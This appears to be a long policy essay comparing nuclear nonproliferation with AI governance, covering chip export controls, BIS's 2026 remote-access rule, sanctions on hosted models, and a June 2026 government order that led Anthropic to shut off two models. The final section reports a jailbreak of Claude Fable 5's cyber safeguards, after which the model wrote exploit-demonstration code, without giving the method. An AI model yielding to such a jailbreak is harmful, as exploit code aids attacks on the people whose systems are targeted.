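Kroenig counted only transfers by governments, which leaves out the most damaging loss of enrichment technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His job gave him access to centrifuge designs. Although Urenco had sold Pakistan nothing, Khan took copies of the designs home at the end of 1975, along with knowledge of which European firms made the parts. He went on to lead Pakistan's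 enrichment programme.

From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig treats this as state policy because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported it, though it is often described as Khan's private smuggling network. Kroenig's data also list China as the source of Pakistan's enrichment technology, although Pakistan had started with stolen Dutch designs. The eightfold estimate may therefore include some of the effect of theft.

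Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) raises the more basic objection that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges without foreign help. According to Miller's account of the paper, most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. If Kemp is right, technology controls can delay but not stop a determined government, and most countries lack the bomb because they don't want it enough.

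Kroenig gives more weight to practical experience. Centrifuge rotors spin at around 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq spent billions of dollars and tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on electromagnetic separation. It never got a bomb, but Miller points out that it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme, and that foreign governments had missed most of its work.

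Iraq fits both accounts. Withholding the technology seems to have delayed its nuclear weapons programme by about a decade, but Iraq might still have built a weapon if it had not invaded Kuwait. Controls on technology probably delay most programmes by years. How much the delay helps depends on whether other governments notice the programme and use the time to persuade the country to give it up.

### When suppliers became unreliable

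A country is more likely to go without its own enrichment plant if it trusts its fuel suppliers. Until the early 1970s, the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist world. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, stopped signing new enrichment contracts because existing orders had filled its capacity. Foreign utilities that had planned reactors around American fuel could no longer be sure of getting it.

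Brazil, one of the affected customers, agreed in 1975 to buy reactors from West Germany along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kroenig includes Germany's help to Brazil among his twelve cases of sensitive assistance.

European governments had already begun to reduce their dependence. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to Urenco, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973. The American suspension made both projects easier to justify. The new plants belonged to American allies and gave utilities elsewhere a choice of supplier, so they weren't a proliferation problem in themselves. But they also meant the technology could leak from more places, and Khan took his designs from one of them.

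The dispute over Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai, was about policy rather than capacity. An American company had built its two reactors, and in 1963 the United States had agreed to supply their fuel for 30 years. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear sites. India refused to accept such safeguards.

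The Indian government argued that the United States could not change an agreement after signing it. American opponents of the shipments answered that a supplier should not keep sending fuel to a country that had just tested a bomb. After several years of delayed deliveries, the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would supply the fuel instead. France could do so because the other main suppliers didn't adopt the American rule until 1992. India kept its uninspected sites, and other customers saw that a new American law could override an agreement the United States had already signed.

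Argentina reacted more strongly. After the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors in the late 1970s, Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and revealed it in 1983.

On the other hand, a supplier has influence because it can cut off supply. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes, and it helped that both depended on American nuclear cooperation. A supplier therefore needs customers to believe both that fuel will keep coming and that it will stop if they pursue a bomb. Customers can believe both if the supplier sets the grounds for a cutoff in advance and sticks to them. Tarapur did so much damage because the United States changed the grounds halfway through the contract.

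### Recent requests for enrichment

Suppliers have never agreed on a complete ban. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that didn't already have it, but they couldn't reach a consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration instead tried to attach conditions to individual agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess at all, a commitment that became known as the "gold standard". *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) described a revival of proposals of this kind, including many for guaranteed fuel supply.

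The United States has since moved away from the gold standard. In late August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress an agreement that would make uranium enrichment possible in Saudi Arabia, up to just under 20%, as the Washington think tank FDD reported in *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Enriching uranium to that level is most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Two letters attached to the agreement remained classified.

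The Arms Control Association (2026) warned that the Saudi plant might use American technology and objected that the agreement substitutes bilateral inspections for the Additional Protocol. These inspections appear to cover only a limited number of sites where the two countries work together, so they would do little to rule out a secret plant elsewhere. The administration considers the inspections an adequate substitute.

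South Korea imports all the enriched uranium its reactors use, and it has also wanted for years to enrich its own. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, the United States supported a process that would lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there.

Trouble buying fuel isn't why either country is asking. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power station yet, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. A better fuel guarantee would do little for a government that wants the option of a weapon, though it might do more for one that mainly worries about a supplier cutting it off.

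### Five conditions

The nuclear studies and cases above suggest five conditions under which supplying a service while withholding the technology limits proliferation. These conditions are an inference, and no treaty or study sets them out in this form.

1. The service does not teach the technology. A utility can run its reactors on imported fuel for decades without learning how to build a centrifuge. Training is different, which is why American law restricts advice as well as equipment.
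2. The product cannot serve the forbidden use without the withheld technology. Reactor fuel can't make a nuclear explosion unless someone enriches it further. The plutonium in used fuel is the weak point.
3. The supplier can tell how customers use the product. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, and they only have to notice a missing one in time for other governments to react.
4. Supply is reliable enough that customers forgo their own plant. Brazil and Argentina both looked for their own enrichment technology after American supply became uncertain.
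5. No outside supplier offers the technology. Pakistan got help from China, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Egypt, which couldn't find a supplier, did not get far.

Much of the separation in nuclear trade depends on physics. Even if governments were careless, a buyer would learn nothing about centrifuges from reactor fuel and could not use it as an explosive. Reliable supply and the absence of rival sellers depend on politics. Supply has failed and rival sellers have appeared, each several times since the 1950s.

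The evidence is also stronger for some conditions than for others. Kroenig's results and the case histories both support the condition about outside suppliers. The evidence for the condition about reliable supply is weaker, because many customers never considered building a plant, while Saudi Arabia wants one for reasons that have little to do with fuel. A country might still steal the technology, as Pakistan did, or develop its own, as Kemp expects. Meeting the five conditions only makes that slower and less attractive.

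### Nuclear institutions for AI

Most people who apply nuclear policy to AI have focused on its treaties and inspectors more than on the trade in fuel. Belfield (2024) makes one of the more detailed proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then check that their rules were adequate, and would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the counterpart to the NPT, countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

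Belfield argues for controlling chips because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide produce each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Large training runs are also becoming easier to notice. Belfield estimated that a run of 2×10²⁹ operations, which might be possible by 2030, would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Only a handful of companies could afford such a run.

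The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, or if huge data centres became unnecessary because algorithms improved or training could be spread across many sites.

Belfield's bargain offers countries more than the nuclear one does. A country that accepts nuclear safeguards can buy fuel fairly easily, but it usually can't buy centrifuges. A country that joined the Secure Chips Agreement would receive chips it could use to train its own models, which resembles buying an enrichment plant under inspection. This gives countries a better reason to join, but it relies more heavily on the inspectors.

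Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more weight on sharing benefits. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use tools such as chip export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The group could share benefits by offering access to hosted models while keeping the weights, which would be quite close to selling nuclear fuel.

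The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953. It is a mixed precedent because it helped create the IAEA and gave many countries a reason to accept inspections, but also spread research reactors and training around the world. Fuhrmann linked that kind of help to weapons programmes, and Iran's Tehran reactor came from Atoms for Peace. A modern version would have to distinguish more carefully between letting people use a model and teaching them to build one.

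In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrow two ideas from nuclear policy. They propose deterrence to restrain rival great powers, and nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their nonproliferation measures are tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

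Nuclear controls mostly slow down governments. A terrorist group has little hope of running an enrichment plant, even with the designs, but a small group could run stolen model weights. Delaying a government by ten years might be a success, but a single leak of weights to a terrorist group could defeat the purpose of the control.

The Khan case is a warning for AI companies. Khan was an insider at a subcontractor, and Urenco was handling technology that three governments already treated as secret. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three, the point at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or insiders.

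### Objections to the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Nuclear weapons depend on scarce materials that inspectors can measure, while AI spreads through software and research that many companies and universities produce. They prefer rules suited to particular sectors and uses.

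A supporter of the nuclear comparison could reply that nobody proposes to control all of AI. Belfield's plan would apply to perhaps five to ten companies and exempt ordinary models. The breadth of AI's uses also favors selling access, because a hosted model gives customers most of the benefit without handing over the weights. The comparison is therefore more apt on this point than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, but their argument about diffusion is stronger. If a comparable open-weight model is available a few months later, withholding the original protects very little after that, and an agreement among American companies cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one.

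Know-how may be even harder to control than weights. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, whereas a centrifuge plant seems much easier to find.

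Scher also gives reasons to think the problem is manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need far more chips, which are easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and place inspectors inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Some precedents are less encouraging. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, but no member has ever requested one.

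These methods assume that the most valuable know-how is in people's heads. The need for this tacit knowledge slowed Iraq's engineers and kept Chinese technicians in Pakistan until the enrichment plant worked. But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time governments could agree on a ban. The know-how would then be in a model's weights, and anyone who stole them could use the model to do AI research.

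## Does export law reach the remote use of a model?

American export law controls what leaves the country, and a hosted model can serve foreigners without leaving it. A company in Jakarta that sends questions to a model in Virginia does not ordinarily need an export licence, and neither does the provider. There are exceptions for help with weapons, and since November 2026 a rule on advanced chips has applied to some models that run in data centres abroad. Sanctions and arms-export law cover services directly, so they sometimes apply where ordinary export controls don't.

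### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to commodities, software and technology. Sending any of these out of the United States is an export, whatever the means, such as shipping chips or emailing a design file.

"Technology" here means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do related work such as installing or repairing it. Instructions for making an advanced chip are technology, but a sales report written on a computer containing the chip is not. A company releases technology when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange. Inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code, so a company releases nothing to a visitor who watches a machine run without learning how it works.

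Like the American rules on nuclear assistance, the EAR also cover some disclosures made inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, disclosing controlled technology or source code there to a foreigner who is not a permanent resident counts as an export to that person's country. Training slides from SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry's trade association, list phone calls, webinars, factory tours and access to a computer among the ways such a disclosure can happen.

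When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only its answers cross the border, and under these definitions most of them are not technology as the EAR uses the term. An answer that explained how to make a controlled item might be technology, whether or not the model itself was exported.

### The cloud computing opinions

In October 2008 a company asked how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. If a customer abroad exported the results of a calculation, the provider was not the exporter. But if the provider sent the customer non-public software, or a non-public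 manual for using the system, that would be an export.

A lesser-known part of the opinion dealt with hardware. At the time, companies could export some computers without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied when the computer's new owner used it to provide a service. The only exception was where a cloud pooled many machines and nobody could tell which of them a given customer was using. So BIS could already restrict a computer's remote use in 2009 by attaching a condition to its export, and it used this method again in 2026.

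In January 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign-national system administrators in the United States handle customers' data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to a hosted model. It concerned a company's online store whose customers used applications on a server without downloading them, and it treated this like the service in the 2009 opinion. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. That was true even where the software contained strong encryption and the user was a foreign government that would have needed a licence to receive a copy.

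The 2014 opinion describes an API quite well if we replace "application" with "model". But BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in such a case. This caveat matters more for a model than for the software of 2014, because a model can give customers knowledge they did not already have, whereas a cloud spreadsheet rearranges the customer's own numbers.

Both opinions also depend on the facts the companies presented. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and neither opinion considered a system that can write software or plan an experiment. The two opinions were still the main published guidance in June 2026, when the government cut off foreign use of two hosted models by letter.

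### Help with weapons

The 2009 opinion left cloud providers with some duties. A separate section of the EAR, § 744.6, restricts what Americans may do for certain weapons programmes, even if they export nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that an American needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world, or missile work in a listed group of countries. BIS has since widened the section, which now also covers nuclear explosives and, in countries such as China and Russia, military intelligence.

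Whether a provider breaks the rule depends on what it knows. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't avoid it by deliberately ignoring the facts. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running. A cloud provider in that position would rarely know enough to break the rule.

The provider of a hosted model is in a different position because prompts and answers pass through its machines, and it often screens them. If its filters flagged a customer who kept asking how to stabilise a nerve agent, and its staff read the exchange and left the account open, the company would struggle to deny knowledge. Monitoring therefore gives a provider more control over misuse but also increases its legal exposure. But § 744.6 does not address misuse by a customer whom nobody has noticed.

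### The control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to regulate models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, identifies a controlled item, and the E marks it as technology.) An American company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for trusted companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

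The rule exempted open-weight models, in line with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) general practice of not requiring licenses for published material. It also added no restrictions on customers of hosted models. In the rule's explanatory text, BIS wrote that a strategy based on where weights and large chip clusters are located would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through user applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions."

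An American company with customers in Brazil could have answered their requests from a data centre in Virginia without any new permission, but it would have needed authorisation to copy the weights to a data centre in São Paulo for faster responses. BIS recognised that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it planned to allow this under security conditions.

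BIS treated renting out chips more strictly than supplying a model's answers. To receive advanced chips under the main exception for allies, a company had to certify that it would not rent customers from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. It could rent them a smaller amount to run a finished model.

This was the closest any country had come to the division that nuclear export rules make between a product and the means of making it. A foreign customer could buy a model's answers freely, but supplying the weights, or enough chips to produce new weights, required permission. The rule never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*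 (2026), the rescission removed ECCN 4E091 and a companion provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

The United States has no export control written specifically for closed weights. Unpublished weights probably still count as software or technology under the general definitions, so a company could need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, a blacklisted firm or a weapons programme. It apparently would not need one for most other destinations. Governments restrict enrichment technology by law, but the United States mostly relies on AI companies to keep model weights secret for commercial reasons.

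### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also closed part of the gap, which CNAS had pointed out in 2023, that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

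The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, § 744.24, to the EAR. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Data centres that already serve covered companies on this scale must have a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days later, if they want to continue. Some news reports mistakenly gave that deadline as the date the rule took effect.

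BIS set the threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, and for a single chip it is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (length of each number in bits)

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. To get the aggregate figure, a data centre adds up the TPP of all the relevant chips. National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the line:

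| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is very little for training but a good deal more for inference. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined an advanced model in the Diffusion Rule. Even at a tenth of their 16-bit speed, the same chips could generate around 900,000 tokens a second with a model the size of Inkling. A covered company just under the limit could therefore run a decent chatbot business but could not train a leading model. The Diffusion Rule had a higher limit and let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

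The covered customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip seller usually doesn't know who will rent the chips it sells. BIS therefore expects the seller to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

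The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Johor lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers, and in 2027 rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Although the chips haven't moved or changed owner, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", for which the data centre needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads.

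BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. The data centre must provide the computing power for this purpose alone, and the exporter must report the arrangement. The exception excludes anything that generates new content, so a shopping site's product rankings could qualify but its chatbot could not. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found the exception inconsistent with the rule's preamble, which suggests that existing operators may serve recommender systems for only 90 days without a licence.

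The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Someone may need to get a licence before a Chinese company can rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not before it rents the same chips from an American provider in Virginia. This looks odd for a rule about access to computing power, but it follows from regulating that access through the movement of chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects BIS to clarify the point.

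The rule could still have a large effect. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third (equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s) of what it can use to train the most advanced models. These estimates come from a model and are unstable, since ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third in April. The effect also depends on enforcement and on licensing, where BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what factors it will consider.

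### Does the rule reach a finished hosted model?

Export law can reach the remote use of a model if the model runs abroad. A company that buys answers from a model doesn't rent chips in the ordinary sense, and BIS left such sales alone in 2025, but it aimed the new rule at computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that, under the preamble, the restriction also includes a data centre whose direct customer is not itself covered but trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to it. Jones Day interprets the rule the same way in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

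An American AI company that serves its model from rented chips in Ireland might therefore create a licensing problem for the Irish data centre if enough of its customers are Chinese companies. The company could serve the same customers from Virginia without creating this problem. Both points would hold whether the model was the most capable in the world or an open-weight model that the customers could download themselves, because the threshold measures the hardware, not the model.

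It is unclear how to count the hardware when thousands of customers share it. Suppose the AI company uses 10,000 H100s in Ireland and 2% of its traffic comes from covered companies. Their share of the work is equivalent to 200 chips, or about 3.2 million TPP, well under the limit. But every request might run on any of the chips, and if covered companies have "access" to all of them, the figure is 158 million, about 13 times the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found no clear answer even to the simpler question of whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate covered customers.

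The first way of counting seems more sensible, because under the second a single Chinese subscriber could push a large foreign data centre over the threshold. A cautious data centre operator might still prefer a tenant that refuses all Chinese customers, so the rule could reduce sales of hosted models without clearly prohibiting them.

### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. It also lets the government regulate Americans' activities, even when they export nothing, if those activities relate to certain listed purposes, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. The Act does not mention one foreign company renting computers to another, such as a Malaysian company renting them to a Chinese one. WilmerHale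 argues that BIS appears to be claiming new authority over a service that foreigners provide, and that this departs from the 2009 opinion.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls." BIS's best argument is that the rule still regulates chips. The EAR already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, and governments have long sold sensitive goods on conditions about how the buyer may use them. Before 2009, BIS placed conditions on remote use when it approved some computer exports. According to the Federal Register, its January 2026 terms for selling certain advanced chips to China also required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

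This works well for new sales, where the buyer knows the condition before taking the chips, but less well for chips already abroad, whose owners bought them under different rules. BIS also contends that part of the restriction isn't new. The October 2023 rule barred sending advanced chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets this to cover chips sent to a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with years of official advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

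BIS's position is weaker still because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act lets it control. It apparently thought it needed the power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, took the vote as a sign that geography would no longer limit American chip controls. But WilmerHale reported on November 18 that the bill had still not become law, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

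The bill would matter for hosted models as well as rented chips, because it concerns remote access to items on the control list and every leading model runs on such items. If BIS restored the control-list entry for closed weights, using a hosted model would arguably be remote use of a listed item. BIS could then regulate API access directly, which the 2014 opinion rules out for ordinary software.

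A court may not settle for a long time whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed the bill. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules, so a data centre operator would have to sue on narrower grounds. Politics could change the rule sooner. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale took this as evidence of a split within the government.

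### Laws that already cover services

Other laws, such as the American rules on nuclear assistance and arms exports, never had this difficulty because they apply to services as such. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, an American needs permission to provide a "defense service". This includes helping or training a foreign person to design, make, repair or use a military item. The department holds that such help can need permission even if it draws only on public information.

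In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying one of the space company Loral's satellites crashed. Loral's engineers helped review the accident and shared their findings with China. The State Department charged that this advice was an unlicensed defence service, even though Loral had sold China no rocket parts. In 2002, Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting wrongdoing.

A hosted model that helped a foreign engineer correct a missile's guidance system would be giving much the same kind of help as a defence service. It is unsettled whether its provider would be "furnishing" that service, since the rules are based on the assumption that a person or company knows whom it is assisting and with what. If it would, the provider could be liable for conversations that none of its employees read. These rules cover only military items, so they do not apply to most uses of a model.

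Sanctions are much broader than export controls. American sanctions on Iran prohibit supplying goods, technology or services to the country, whether from the United States or by an American anywhere. Answering an Iranian customer's requests is a service, so the prohibition applies even if the model's weights stay in Virginia. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded cloud companies that they might need a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control for services that the EAR did not cover.

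The Treasury enforces sanctions law against technology companies. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay it about $3 million over software and related services, some of them supplied from servers in the United States and Ireland, that had reached sanctioned customers. Many of these customers had bought through resellers, so Microsoft often didn't know who they were. An AI company that sells access to its model through other firms faces the same problem.

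In June 2024, the United States needed two measures to restrict Russia's access to certain business and industrial design software. BIS restricted exports of the software to Russia, but export law covered only the transfer of copies, so a Russian company could still have used the software in the cloud. The Treasury therefore simultaneously prohibited Americans from providing cloud services for it.

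American sanctions have exceptions that might protect some use of hosted models. The Treasury permits many internet communication services for Iranians, including translation and online learning, to help them get around their government's censorship. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" such as books and films from most sanctions. But the Treasury reads this exemption to cover only works that already exist, and a model writes each answer when a user asks for it.

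The European Union has gone further and named AI in a sanctions law. Its nineteenth package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine, adopted in October 2025, prohibited providing AI services to the Russian government and to companies and other organisations established in Russia. It also banned high-performance and quantum computing services. The AI ban applies even when no chips, software or weights are exported, so an EU company may not sell a Russian firm answers from a model that runs only in Paris. It also applies regardless of the model's capability, covering a weak customer-service chatbot as well as a model that can find flaws in an operating system.

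Sanctions therefore offer the clearest legal basis for refusing access to a hosted model, but they target particular countries, organisations or people. The United States has not imposed such sanctions on China as a whole. A Chinese company can generally pay to use a model hosted in Virginia if the provider is willing to sell, the company is on no blacklist and is not seeking help with weapons, and the government has not ordered the provider to stop.

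## What happened when the United States cut off foreign use of two models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans. The public version came back on July 1, before any court had decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

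### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong filters to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

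Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

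The order didn't mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, because an account and a likely location don't reveal a user's citizenship. Blocking all traffic from abroad would not have been enough, because Anthropic would still have broken the order whenever a foreign student in Boston logged in. So it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business, which also sells Anthropic's models, announced the same night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

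Nationality rules work reasonably well for a chip company that can check the passports of a few hundred engineers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. To obey such a rule without a shutdown, it would have needed to verify every user's citizenship in advance, including that of people using other companies' products built on its API.

The shutdown also shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. The dispute over fuel for India's Tarapur reactors lasted for years, and a reactor can run for a while on the fuel already in its core, but Anthropic's customers were left with only the answers they had saved.

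### Two accounts of the trigger

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the company responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. By his account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained of the company's "recklessness". Officials also believed they had made clear to Anthropic that this release would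 be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

Anthropic disputed most of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the software flaws it uncovered were minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company also said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

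Anthropic later acknowledged, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown denied foreign attackers very little, because they could have used Kimi instead.

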